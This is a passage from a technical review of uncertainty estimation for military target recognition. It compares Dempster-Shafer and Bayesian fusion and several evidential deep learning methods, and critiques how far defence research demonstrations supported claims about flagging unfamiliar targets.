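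Buede (1988), in *Shafer-Dempster and Bayesian reasoning*, replied a year later that Bogler had misdescribed the Bayesian method. For example, Buede rejected the claim that it forces every sensor to report at one common level. Buede also showed that all of Bogler's examples of Dempster's rule gave the same results as ordinary probability theory.

In the tank example, a Bayesian can handle reports at different levels by asking how likely each report would be for each vehicle. Only the ratios matter. If the radar's report has a relative likelihood of 1 for either tank and 0.3 for the other two vehicles, and the infrared report has 1 for the T-72 and 0.4 for everything else, multiplying them gives 1 for the T-72, 0.4 for the T-62 and 0.12 for each of the others. Dempster's rule gives exactly the same numbers as plausibilities. With equal prior probabilities, the T-72 has a probability of 0.61.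 Pearl, a leading advocate of Bayesian networks, reached a similar conclusion. He thought belief functions offered a rich language for describing evidence, but that the available methods for turning evidence into decisions could not use that richness and faced competition from simpler likelihood methods.

*A target identification comparison of Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer multisensor fusion* (Buede and Girardi, 1997) tested both methods on a broad range of simulated aircraft identification scenarios. Each method had to work out an aircraft's type, class and nature when some reports were missing and others belonged to a different aircraft. The Bayesian results approached their long-run answer much faster, and probability theory could handle all the complications. The journal printed a correction in July 2000 (listed in VisionBib's *ATR -- Multiple Sensors, Multiple Algorithms, Fusion*), which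 anyone relying on the result should read. Dempster-Shafer's slower convergence is roughly what one would expect, because it leaves mass on a set until another report narrows it down. The delay matters when an aircraft is approaching, but convergence speed on listed aircraft is little guide to how either method treats unlisted ones.

A Dempster–Shafer system also needs an extra step to determine which identity to report before anyone can act, because it assigns mass to overlapping sets of identities. This step is usually the pignistic transformation, which divides the mass on each set equally among its members. In the tank example, the T-72 gets 0.60 + 0.28/2 + 0.12/4, or 0.77. If the rules of engagement required a probability of at least 0.7, this system would declare a T-72, but the Bayesian one, at 0.61, would not.

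Other conversions exist, and the choice of conversion can change which platform is rated most probable. El-Mahassni and White applied four of them to the same set of masses. Two gave the highest probability to a friendly platform, at 0.42 and 0.43, and another split the probability evenly among three candidates. The fourth gave 0.51 to a hostile platform, because it assigns most of the mass shared by a set to whichever member already has some mass of its own.

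### Zadeh's counterexample

In a 1984 review of Shafer's book, Lotfi Zadeh described a patient who sees two doctors. One gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, and the product of its two probabilities is 0.0001. The rest is conflict, so κ is 0.9999. Dempster's rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999, which gives the tumour a probability of 1 even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

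If a radar assigns 0.99 to the T-72 and 0.01 to the BTR-70, and an infrared sensor assigns 0.99 to the ZIL-131 and 0.01 to the BTR-70, Dempster's rule gives the BTR-70 a mass of 1. An unfamiliar vehicle that resembles a tank on radar and a truck in infrared could produce this pattern. The system would then report maximum confidence in the BTR-70, even though the conflict between the sensors is a strong reason to suspect that the vehicle is not on its list.

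One reply is that the inputs are at fault. El-Mahassni and White note that Bayesian methods give a similar answer unless the prior information is set carefully, and that a zero from one source rules out an identity no matter how strongly the other supports it. They advise leaving some mass on the whole frame. If each sensor moves just 1 percent of its mass there, Dempster's rule gives 0.49 to the T-72, 0.49 to the ZIL-131 and about 0.015 to the BTR-70. This result is far more sensible, but it still implies that the vehicle is almost certainly one of two listed types.

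Another reply is that the problem lies in how Zadeh set up the example. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a software package for belief functions, models the two diagnoses as a small network and gets a realistic answer from Dempster's rule. The disjunctive rule gives the same answer. That rule assumes only that at least one source is reliable, so it assigns each product of masses to the union of the two sets instead of their overlap.

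The reply that bears most directly on unfamiliar targets came from Philippe Smets, whose transferable belief model keeps the conflict and assigns it to the empty set. In the vehicle example, the BTR-70 gets 0.0001 and the empty set 0.9999. Ronald Yager proposed yet another rule, which moves the conflict to the whole frame. The same two reports can therefore lead to very different conclusions:

| Rule | Result for the radar and infrared reports |
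|---|---|
| Dempster | 1 on the BTR-70 |
| Disjunctive | 0.98 on "T-72 or ZIL-131", nearly all the rest on pairs that include the BTR-70 |
| Yager | 0.0001 on the BTR-70, 0.9999 on the whole frame |
| Smets | 0.0001 on the BTR-70, 0.9999 on the empty set |

Dempster's rule can also hide conflict between less extreme reports. In one of El-Mahassni and White's invented cases, the first sensor assigns 0.7 to a friendly platform and the second assigns it 0.6, with the rest spread over hostile and neutral platforms. Dempster's rule gives the friendly platform 0.91. A third sensor then assigns 0.6 to a neutral platform and 0.4 to the whole frame. Dempster's result stays at 0.91 because the second sensor ruled out that neutral platform by assigning it nothing. Under Smets's rule, the mass on the empty set rises from 0.54 to 0.82.

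### "One of these" and "none of these"

With the T-62 off the list again, the frame contains the T-72, BTR-70 and ZIL-131. Mass on the whole frame means that the target is one of these three vehicles but the sensor can't determine which. A camera pointed into fog should put all its mass there. Smets's mass on the empty set can mean that the target is none of the three. The difference matters to an operator because a second look may identify the target in the first case, but further looks can't in the second, since the target's type isn't on the list.

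The whole-frame reading depends on a closed-world assumption, that the list is complete. El-Mahassni and White warn that treating an incomplete list as complete could lead a system to declare a friendly target hostile and result in fratricide. Smets's rule makes an open-world assumption, which allows the list to be incomplete. In *A Protocol for Selecting a Rule of Combination*, a later paper about sensors that detect cyber attacks, El-Mahassni (2019) includes the choice between these assumptions among the things an analyst should settle before selecting a rule.

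Military researchers still use the open-world version. In *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, Farrell (2022) bases a system for identifying distant targets on this version. Farrell first uses Zadeh's example to argue that Dempster's rule and Bayesian inference both give misleading results when the list of possible answers is incomplete. Farrell interprets the 0.9999 assigned to the empty set as high confidence that the true answer is something neither source considered.

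The empty set collects conflict from every cause, so that interpretation is too generous. A faulty or overconfident sensor, or a report attached to the wrong vehicle, will also add mass to it. In Farrell's own example, two tracks cross. Before the crossing, one track has a mass of 0.9 on one identity and the other has 0.9 on a second identity. Afterwards it is unclear which track is which, so the system combines the two with the disjunctive rule. A new report on one track then gives 0.9 to the second identity. The fused result puts 0.82 on that identity and 0.09 on the empty set, although neither identity is unfamiliar, since both are on the list.

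Mass on the empty set also never decreases, because the empty set's overlap with any other set is empty. Suppose a real T-72 produces a series of independent reports, each with a mass of 0.9 on the T-72 and 0.1 on the BTR-70. The mass on the empty set is 0.18 after two reports and 0.65 after ten. An alarm threshold would therefore have to depend on the number of reports, much as a threshold on mutual information depends on the number of ensemble members.

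The operator may also never see the warning. To produce probabilities for a decision, Smets's model divides masses by one minus the mass on the empty set, which, as El-Mahassni and White point out, restores the closed-world assumption. In the vehicle version of Zadeh's example, the BTR-70 again gets a probability of 1. A display therefore has to show the mass on the empty set separately to warn the operator.

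Even then, no conflict arises if the radar and the infrared sensor both mistake a T-62 for a T-72. An ensemble has the same weakness when all its members make the same mistake. But radar and infrared measure different physical properties, so they have less reason to make the same mistake than networks trained on the same images. Only tests can establish how often they do so for confusers.

### From several sensors to a single network

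Thierry Denoeux applied the theory, previously used to combine a group of sensors, within a single classifier. In a neural network he published in 2000, the pieces of evidence come from prototypes, which are typical examples of each class that the network learns in training. Each prototype assigns some mass to its class and the rest to the whole frame, and Dempster's rule combines the masses from all the prototypes. The mass on the class shrinks as the distance d between the image and the prototype grows. If the mass equals 0.9 × exp(−d²), for instance, it is 0.70 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.016 at a distance of 2.

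An image far from every prototype therefore leaves nearly all the mass on the whole frame. High whole-frame mass can be used to flag a stack of containers, even though it literally means that the object is one of the listed vehicles, which is false in this case. A T-62 with features close to those of the T-72 prototypes would get most of its mass on the T-72 and would not be flagged.

Evidential deep learning takes its vocabulary from a later relative of the theory, Audun Jøsang's subjective logic. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, describe its basic unit, the opinion. An opinion about K classes consists of a belief mass bₖ for each class, an uncertainty mass u and a base rate aₖ for each class, which is the probability that the class would have without any evidence. The masses satisfy

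b₁ + b₂ + … + b_K + u = 1

and the probability of class k is

Pₖ = bₖ + aₖu

In subjective logic, the uncertainty mass is the mass on the whole frame. Subjective logic adds base rates because Dempster–Shafer theory has no prior to use when evidence is lacking. It also matches each opinion to a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities, which allows a neural network to learn opinions from labelled images.

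This kind of opinion can put mass only on single classes and on the whole frame, not on the sets in between. It therefore cannot represent the fused result for the two tanks, which, with the T-62 back on the list, was 0.60 on the T-72, 0.28 on the pair and 0.12 on the whole frame. Splitting the 0.28 evenly between the tanks would give the T-62 a belief of 0.14 that neither sensor supplied. Moving the 0.28 to the whole frame would avoid that, but it would raise the uncertainty mass to 0.40 and discard the radar's evidence against the BTR-70 and the ZIL-131.

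Intermediate sets are useful when the evidence doesn't support a specific identity. Farrell arranges identities in a hierarchy and lets the system report a broader category instead, so an operator might see "tank" rather than a doubtful "T-72". For an unlisted T-62, "tank" would be correct. A network that can express only single classes and total ignorance has no direct way to give that answer.

The opinion also has no mass on the empty set. Gao and colleagues describe a more general type, the hyper-opinion, which restores the intermediate sets but still excludes the empty one. An evidential network's uncertainty score is therefore the mass on the whole frame, which in the original theory means "one of the listed identities, unknown which". Developers use it as if a high value could also mean "none of them". The theory does not guarantee that the score will rise for an unlisted vehicle, so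 that behaviour has to come from training. In Smets's model, conflict between sources put mass on the empty set, but a single network processing a single image has no second sensor to conflict with.

Some researchers have reintroduced the intermediate sets. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, trains networks to predict belief functions over sets of classes and reports better detection of out-of-distribution images than with traditional approaches. Ten classes have 1,013 subsets besides the single classes and the empty set, so the method selects a limited number, such as 20, before training.

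## How an evidential network computes uncertainty in one pass

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced evidential deep learning (EDL) in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018). They trained a single network to output an opinion in the sense of subjective logic, with a belief for each class and one uncertainty mass. EDL needs only one pass per image because it computes uncertainty from the size of the network's outputs. Kaplan worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, which sponsored the research with the UK Ministry of Defence.

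### From logits to vacuity

An evidential network is an ordinary classifier with a different last step. The last layer still produces one logit per class, but ReLU replaces softmax. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The rest is arithmetic:

1. The output for class k is the evidence eₖ, which is never negative and works like a count of observations supporting that class.
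2. Adding one gives αₖ = eₖ + 1. These numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and their sum is S.
3. The belief in class k is bₖ = eₖ / S, and its expected probability is p̂ₖ = αₖ / S.
4. The vacuity is u = K / S, where K is the number of classes. The beliefs and the vacuity sum to one.

With ten classes, the results look like this:

| Evidence | S | Highest belief | Highest expected probability | Vacuity |
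|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 90 for one class | 100 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 45 for each of two classes | 100 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Vacuity is the same in the last two rows because it depends only on the total evidence. An unfamiliar vehicle that produced strong evidence for both a tank and a truck would therefore have low vacuity. Gao and colleagues describe a separate score, dissonance, that rises when evidence conflicts in this way.

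The Dirichlet distribution separates ignorance from ambiguity. If all three of the vehicle recogniser's Dirichlet parameters are 1, the network has no information about the image, and every possible list of class probabilities is equally likely. If all three are 100, the network has strong evidence that the image is ambiguous, and the distribution is concentrated around an even split. The expected probability of each vehicle is one third in both cases, but the vacuity is 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second.

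Softmax loses this information. It gives the same probabilities for logits of 4, 1 and 0 as for −1, −4 and −5. In an evidential network, the first set gives a total S of 8 and a vacuity of 0.375, while the second gives no evidence and a vacuity of 1. Malinin and Gales (2018) show in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* that if αₖ is the exponential of the logit, the expected probabilities are exactly those of softmax. They add that ordinary training does not determine S, because multiplying every αₖ by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged. An evidential network therefore needs a loss that depends on S.

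Vacuity also depends on the number of classes. Total evidence of 90 gives a vacuity of 0.03 with three classes, 0.10 with ten and 0.53 with a hundred, so developers who add vehicle classes have to set the threshold again. Adding one per class is a convention, and Gao and colleagues describe a relaxed version of EDL in which the amount added is adjustable.

### The loss and the penalty on misleading evidence

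Each training image has a label yₖ that is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Sensoy and colleagues take the squared difference between the label and the class probabilities, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. For one image, this comes to

L = Σₖ (yₖ − p̂ₖ)² + Σₖ p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ) / (S + 1)

The first sum is the error of the expected probabilities. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which falls as evidence accumulates. The loss is higher for a confident mistake than for a prediction with no evidence. With ten classes, the loss is 0.01 when the network puts evidence of 90 on the correct class, 0.98 when it has no evidence, and 1.81 when it puts the 90 on a wrong class.

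This loss can still leave some misleading evidence in place. A digit recogniser may learn that a large loop is evidence for a zero, although some sixes have a similar loop. If the training set contains few such sixes, reducing the evidence from loops may raise the loss on the zeros by more than it lowers the loss on the sixes. Sensoy and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

λₜ × KL( Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) ), with λₜ = min(1, t/10)

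Here α̃ is the list of Dirichlet parameters with the correct class reset to 1, and t is the number of the current epoch, or pass through the training set. The KL divergence measures how far the evidence for the wrong classes is from zero. If all the evidence supports the correct class, the penalty is zero. With ten classes, evidence of 90 for one wrong class gives a penalty of about 19.6 at full weight, far more than the squared-error loss, which cannot exceed 2. For an image that the network can't classify correctly, the total loss is therefore lowest when it produces no evidence.

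The penalty's weight, λₜ, rises to its full value over the first ten epochs, because a full penalty from the start could drive the evidence for misclassified images to zero before the network learns to classify them.

Every training image belongs to a listed class, so the network never sees a T-62, and no term in the loss involves an unfamiliar object. The penalty trains the network to assign little evidence to a T-72 that it would otherwise mistake for a BTR-70, and developers hope that it will also assign little evidence to a T-62. According to Gao and colleagues, a later paper found that the original method lowers its confidence on difficult images near the boundary between classes but remains highly confident on out-of-distribution (OOD) images.

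### The original tests

Sensoy and colleagues tested EDL with LeNet, a small image network, against ordinary softmax, MC dropout, a deep ensemble and several other Bayesian methods. On images from the listed classes, the accuracies in percent were:

| Method | MNIST digits | Five CIFAR-10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 99.4 | 76 |
| MC dropout | 99.5 | 84 |
| Deep ensemble | 99.3 | 79 |
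| EDL | 99.3 | 83 |

EDL therefore reduced accuracy little or not at all on these small problems. Two further tests used unfamiliar images. In the first, networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits received letters from the notMNIST collection. In the second, networks trained on the dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks in CIFAR-10 received its aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer. In both tests, the evidential network gave the unfamiliar images higher predictive entropy than dropout, the ensemble or any other method did. Sensoy and colleagues published these results as curves, without an AUROC or a miss rate for any method.

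The curves are weaker evidence of detection than they appear, because they cover only the unfamiliar images. A network that was unsure about everything would score best on them but could not tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones. To compare EDL fairly with methods that have no vacuity, Sensoy and colleagues scored every method by entropy, so these tests did not measure how well vacuity detects unfamiliar inputs. Entropy may have favoured EDL, because EDL adds one to the evidence for every class, which keeps the probabilities away from zero. With evidence of 90 for one class out of ten and none for the others, the entropy is still 0.50, against a maximum of 2.30. A softmax network can easily produce an entropy much closer to zero.

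The CIFAR-10 test is closer to the military problem, because cats resemble dogs and cars resemble trucks much as a T-62 resembles a T-72. But the published curve pools all five unfamiliar classes, so high entropy on aeroplanes and birds could hide low entropy on cats.

The third test used adversarial examples, which are images altered to cause mistakes. Sensoy and colleagues made them with the fast gradient sign method, the same kind of pixel shift that developers can use when training deep ensembles. On altered digits, MC dropout had the highest accuracy but was overconfident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones. EDL was less accurate, but its wrong predictions had very high entropy. On the five CIFAR-10 classes, EDL's wrong predictions also had higher entropy than those of the other methods. Sensoy and colleagues left out the deep ensemble because its training had already included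 adversarial examples. The attack was designed to change the predicted class, not to lower the uncertainty score.

### Training on unfamiliar examples

If the loss never involves an unfamiliar object, an obvious remedy is to add some. The prior networks of Malinin and Gales, published in the same year as EDL, do this directly. The developer collects a second set of training images from outside the listed classes, and the network learns a different target for each set:

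L = E_familiar[ KL( Dir(α̂) ‖ Dir(α) ) ] + E_unfamiliar[ KL( Dir(1, …, 1) ‖ Dir(α) ) ]

For a familiar image, the target α̂ is a Dirichlet distribution concentrated on the correct class, and the developer chooses how sharp to make it. For an unfamiliar image, the target is the flat distribution, which has a vacuity of 1. Malinin and Gales reported that their method detected OOD images better than earlier methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

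Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) argued in *Posterior Network* that no collection of examples can cover every unknown, the same objection that Bendale and Boult had raised to an "other" class. They added that a prior network can produce a huge total for an input unlike its training data. They trained one on digits, with random noise as the unfamiliar set, and found that it became more confident for inputs far from the data. A developer of a military recogniser could train on containers, trees and civilian lorries, but a T-62 resembles none of these. A developer who had images of T-62s might find it simpler to add the T-62 to the list.

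Unfamiliar examples can also be generated instead of collected. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (2021) describes a 2020 method by Sensoy and co-authors that uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. A generator learns to alter the codes of real training images, and the classifier then trains on both the real images and the artificial images made from the altered codes.

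Gao and colleagues explain that the artificial images should be similar to the training images but distinguishable from them. Such images resemble confusers more closely than random noise does. However, an altered image of a T-72 may not look like any real vehicle, or it may look like a T-72 in unusual light. In the second case, the network would learn to flag a listed target. Gao and colleagues also describe a later method that generates both near and distant examples, on the grounds that a network needs both.

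### Limiting the evidence with a density model

Charpentier and colleagues proposed posterior networks, which need no unfamiliar examples. One part of the network compresses each image into a short list of features z. Another part, a normalizing flow, learns a probability density for each class, which shows how common each combination of features is among that class's training images. The Dirichlet parameters are then

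αₖ = 1 + Nₖ × p(z | k)

where Nₖ is the number of training images of class k. Suppose the recogniser had 500 training images of the T-72. An image in a region where the T-72 density is 0.2 gets evidence of 100 for that tank. If the other two classes contribute nothing, the vacuity is 0.03. Where the density is 0.0001, the evidence is 0.05 and the vacuity is 0.98.

A density has to integrate to one, so a high value in one region forces low values elsewhere. The evidence for the T-72, summed over all possible features, can never exceed 500, the number of images the network learned from. EDL and prior networks have no such limit. Charpentier and colleagues reported state-of-the-art OOD detection with this density-based method.

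The limit applies to features, though, not images. If the network compresses a T-62 into the same features as a T-72, the T-62 goes unflagged, as it would with Denoeux's prototypes. Modelling the density of whole images would avoid that compression, but it takes far more computation. Charpentier and colleagues also point out that such models have sometimes failed to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Yoon and Kim (2025) write in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* that the performance of posterior networks depends heavily on accurate density estimates, which are hard to obtain with many features.

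### When zero evidence stops the learning

The network should output zero evidence for a T-62, but not for a training image. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) proves that the network learns nothing from a training image for which it outputs zero evidence, even though the correct label is available.

Training adjusts the weights using the gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when each logit changes slightly. ReLU turns every negative logit into zero evidence, so a small change in a negative logit leaves the evidence and the loss unchanged, and the gradient is zero. Softplus and the exponential function are smoother and always give some evidence, but their gradients shrink toward zero as the evidence does. The penalty on misleading evidence does not help the network learn from images with little or no evidence, because it only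 reduces evidence.

Pandey and colleagues showed this with four MNIST digits. An ordinary softmax network soon classified all four correctly. An evidential network with ReLU learned two of them and then produced almost no evidence for the other two, so its accuracy stayed at 50 percent. The problem is worse with many classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, an evidential network with ReLU and the squared-error loss reached about 36 percent accuracy, nearly 40 points below softmax.

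A military recogniser could therefore keep assigning high vacuity to a listed T-72 seen from an unusual angle, however often it appears in the training set. The operator would then see a known target wrongly flagged as unfamiliar.

Pandey and colleagues remedy this by adding a term to the loss, −u × z, where z is the logit of the correct class and u is the vacuity. The term applies only when z is negative. It gives an image with zero evidence a gradient of −1 for the correct class, which pushes that class's evidence up. The effect weakens as vacuity falls. They also propose a new function for turning logits into evidence, which is exponential for negative logits and linear for positive ones.

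Most of the improvement in accuracy comes from replacing ReLU with the exponential function. With a logarithmic loss in place of squared error, CIFAR-100 accuracy was 55.5 percent with ReLU and 75.8 percent with the exponential. Adding the new term raised accuracy with the exponential to only 76.0 percent. Gao and colleagues note that most recent work had already switched to softplus or the exponential.

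The new term matters more when the penalty on misleading evidence is strong. At one such setting on CIFAR-100, the accuracy of ordinary EDL fell to 34.3 percent, while the regularised version stayed at about 70 percent. A buyer who compared only calibration errors would still have chosen ordinary EDL, because its error was 1.6 percent and the regularised version's was 26.4 percent. Ordinary EDL had the lower error because it gave nearly uniform probabilities for many images and was seldom right about them.

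Removing the penalty also fails. Pandey and colleagues found that, without it, vacuity was low for all the CIFAR-100 test images and stayed low under the fast gradient sign attack. A stronger penalty raised vacuity under attack but lowered accuracy. Developers therefore have to choose, without seeing the unfamiliar targets, a penalty strength that lets the network learn difficult listed images while still producing little evidence for wrong classes.

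### Other distributions

The Dirichlet distribution suits a list of classes, but some outputs are continuous, such as the range to a target. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extended the idea to such quantities. Their network outputs four numbers for each prediction, γ, ν, α and β, which define a distribution over the mean and variance of a bell curve. From these they compute

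prediction = γ, aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1), epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

Suppose a network estimates a range of γ = 2,000 metres, with ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 800. The aleatoric variance is 400, or a standard deviation of 20 metres, and the epistemic standard deviation is 10 metres. ν acts as a count of imaginary observations behind the estimate. If it were only 0.25, the epistemic standard deviation would rise to 40 metres. The training loss decreases as the fit improves, but it also includes a penalty of |y − γ| × (2ν + α), where y is the true value, so the penalty for a given error grows with the amount of evidence the network predicts.

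On nine standard datasets, the evidential network matched or beat MC dropout and ensembles on log-likelihood, which rewards accurate uncertainty as well as accurate predictions. Dropout had the lower average error on six of them. Deep evidential regression has no list of classes, so it cannot directly identify a vehicle as a new type. At best, the range estimate for an unfamiliar vehicle might have high uncertainty.

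Yoon and Kim kept the classes but replaced the Dirichlet with a more general distribution. The Dirichlet distribution that EDL predicts has at most one peak. If an image could be either a T-72 or a BTR-70, it can peak at an even split, but it cannot express "almost certainly one or the other". Their flexible Dirichlet distribution is a mixture:

Σₖ pₖ Dir(α + τeₖ)

Here eₖ is a list with 1 for class k and 0 elsewhere, so each part of the mixture adds τ to the parameter of one class. The network learns the weights pₖ and τ along with α. With α = (2, 2, 1), τ = 20 and weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, half of the mixture is concentrated near the T-72 and half near the BTR-70. A single Dirichlet with parameters (12, 12, 1) gives the same expected probabilities but peaks between the two vehicles. Ordinary EDL is the special case in which τ is 1 and the weights are proportional to α.

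The flexible version also drops the KL penalty. Its loss is the expected squared error plus the squared difference between the weights pₖ and the label. It measures epistemic uncertainty by variance instead of vacuity. Yoon and Kim compared it with EDL and MC dropout on accuracy and on the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which measures how well the uncertainty score separates familiar from unfamiliar images. A perfect AUPR is 100, and the chance level depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images.

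| Training classes | Measure | MC dropout | EDL | Flexible EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) | 82.8 | 83.6 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUPR, house numbers | 51.4 | 79.1 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUPR, CIFAR-100 | 45.6 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy (%) | 65.9 | 45.9 | 69.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUPR, house numbers | 71.8 | 56.2 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUPR, Tiny ImageNet | 74.9 | 70.1 | 80.6 |

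EDL is much better than dropout at detecting unfamiliar images with ten classes, but worse on every measure with a hundred, where its low accuracy is consistent with the zero-evidence problem. Flexible EDL does best throughout, but the comparison does not include deep ensembles, and the dropout baseline looks weak. Dropout's AUPR was only 45.6 on CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100, while a random score would get about 50 because the two standard test sets are the same size.

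## What defence research programmes claimed and what their demonstrations tested

Military sponsors hoped that the methods tested on digits and small photographs could warn a commander when a target recogniser was given something outside its training. How far a demonstration supports that hope depends mostly on what its designers used as the unfamiliar input. Testing with an altered picture of a vehicle type the recogniser was trained on is very different from testing with a type it was never trained on.

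### Evidential networks for "numerous target classification systems"

The broadest claim came from the Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences International Technology Alliance (DAIS ITA), a US-British research partnership. Its *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, which summarises work by Cardiff University and the US Army Research Laboratory, says EDL "can be applied to numerous target classification systems". Such a system would alert decision makers when it could no longer give reliable recommendations, possibly because the operating environment had changed since training.

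According to the same DAIS summary, researchers had tested the initial methods on simulated and academic data and still needed military data sets to evaluate and develop them. "Can be applied" is true in that a developer can fit an evidential last layer to almost any classifier, but academic data could not show whether a military recogniser's vacuity would rise for a T-62.

In support, DAIS cited findings that EDL had detected OOD samples in many applications and that accuracy increases when the system defers its most uncertain decisions. Deferral can improve accuracy even if the score is useless for flagging unfamiliar targets. Suppose a recogniser is tested on 1,000 images, all of vehicles on its list. It names 900 correctly, and half of its 100 mistakes are among the 100 images with the highest uncertainty. If a person takes over those 100 images, the recogniser is left with 50 mistakes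 in 900, and its accuracy rises from 90 to 94.4 percent.

Kaplan, Cho and colleagues had made a similar case in *Uncertainty-aware Artificial Intelligence for More Effective Decision Making* (2018), an abstract for an Army science symposium. They wrote that uncertainty "must be high when the test sample is not representative" of the training data, but the evidence for meeting this requirement was thin. Kaplan's slides, *Uncertainty-Aware AI&ML for Effective Decision Making* (2018), described a cluttered, contested city in which persistent enemies practise deception, but the slide on evidential networks showed a network trained on digits and tested on letters, the notMNIST test from the original EDL paper.

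Kaplan also showed a notional route planner that judged the safety of three routes from reports about two groups of people. With one set of reports, the uncertainty for every route was 0.03 or less. With another, one route had beliefs of 0.02 in "safe" and 0.50 in "danger", and an uncertainty of 0.48, so a commander could see that the planner had little evidence about it. This illustrates well how someone might use an uncertainty value, but it assumes that the value is right.

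### Existing networks and costly mistakes

Six years later, researchers applied the evidential method to larger networks, though still on academic data. In *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification*, Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) took networks already trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and trained them for ten more epochs with the EDL loss. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in each case. An army with a working recogniser could add an evidential score in the same way, without training a new network from scratch.

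To measure uncertainty, they plotted the cumulative distribution of predictive entropy and took the area under the curve. Subtracting that area from one gives the average entropy as a share of its maximum, which is easier to interpret:

| Network | Correctly named images | Misnamed images | "Unfamiliar" images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, before EDL | 2.6% | 22.4% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-10, after EDL | 4.7% | 62.5% | 57.5% |
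| ImageNet, before EDL | 18.5% | 39.9% | 52.5% |
| ImageNet, after EDL | 18.1% | 64.3% | 69.8% |

Entropy on the unfamiliar images rose a lot, while entropy on correctly named images barely changed. This is better evidence than the 2018 curves, which covered only unfamiliar images. The averages still don't give the miss rate at a fixed threshold, because two groups with very different averages can overlap. On CIFAR-10, the misnamed familiar images also ended up with higher average entropy than the unfamiliar ones, so a flag would not tell an operator whether an image was unfamiliar or familiar but misnamed.

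The unfamiliar images for both networks came from CIFAR-100. This is a fair test for the CIFAR-10 network, since the two collections look alike and share no classes. It is a weaker test for the ImageNet network because CIFAR-100 includes lions, tigers and lawn mowers, which are also ImageNet classes. Some of the "unfamiliar" images therefore showed familiar objects, in tiny photographs enlarged to fit the network's input size.

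A more revealing experiment combined the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks into one 110-class classifier, which works only if each network produces little evidence for images from the other's classes. Joint accuracy was 62.4 percent with the original networks and 73.5 percent after EDL training. This result suggests that EDL would help if an army wanted to combine separate tank and truck recognisers in the same way.

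Sensoy and colleagues also tried to make mistakes less costly. Where ordinary EDL adds one to the evidence for every class, their risk-aware version adds the same total, K, but learns to give more of it to classes that are cheap to report wrongly:

pₖ = (eₖ + γₖ) / (K + Σⱼ eⱼ), where the γₖ sum to K

Suppose the worst error is to mistake a ZIL-131 truck for an armoured vehicle, and the network learns to add 0.3 to the evidence for the T-72, 0.3 to the evidence for the BTR-70 and 2.4 to the evidence for the truck. If an image gives evidence of 1 for the T-72 and none for the other two, the truck gets a probability of 0.60 and the T-72 gets 0.33. If the image instead gives evidence of 60 for the T-72, the T-72's probability rises to 0.96.

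In the CIFAR-10 test, confusing two animals or two vehicles carried a penalty of 1, calling an animal a vehicle 10, and calling a vehicle an animal 50. The average penalty was 10.37 with ordinary EDL, 4.92 with an existing cost-sensitive method and 2.58 with the best risk-aware version, at almost the same accuracy. All the test images belonged to listed classes. An unlisted T-62 that produced little evidence would still get a listed name, in this example "truck", which could endanger troops facing a tank. If the T-62 produced strong evidence for the T-72, the adjustment would have little effect. Sensoy and colleagues acknowledge this limit for confident mistakes in general.

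### The Internet of Battlefield Things

*AI research strengthens certainty in battlefield decision-making* (2021) announces a result from the Army Research Laboratory's research alliance on the Internet of Battlefield Things, the Army's name for a network of sensors, devices and weapons that share data in combat. It credits the researchers with teaching neural networks "when to say, 'I am sure,' and be right about it." Maggie Wigness, an Army researcher, named aided target recognition as one of the applications that need such confidence. The announcement also raises the problem of an operator who can't tell why a system has identified something as a tank rather than a civilian. It gives no accuracy or miss rate and doesn't describe the test data.

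The announcement is based on a conference paper, *On Uncertainty and Robustness in Large-Scale Intelligent Data Fusion Systems* (Marlin, Abdelzaher and colleagues, 2020). Its abstract describes a framework for reasoning about where uncertainty comes from, how to represent it and how to reduce it when people, algorithms and learned models work together. The abstract mentions no experiment. Such a framework may be useful to system designers, but it is not a network that reliably indicates when its output is correct.

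*Robust Decision-Making in the Internet of Battlefield Things Using Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cobb, Jalaian and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary image-style networks with Bayesian versions at classifying vehicles from audio recordings. It concluded that correct uncertainty estimates can help lead to robust decisions. Engine noise is much closer to a military sensing problem than handwritten digits are. But a network can give suitable uncertainty scores when choosing between two vehicle types it was trained to recognise and still misclassify an unfamiliar type with high confidence.

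### Drones, birds and altered photographs

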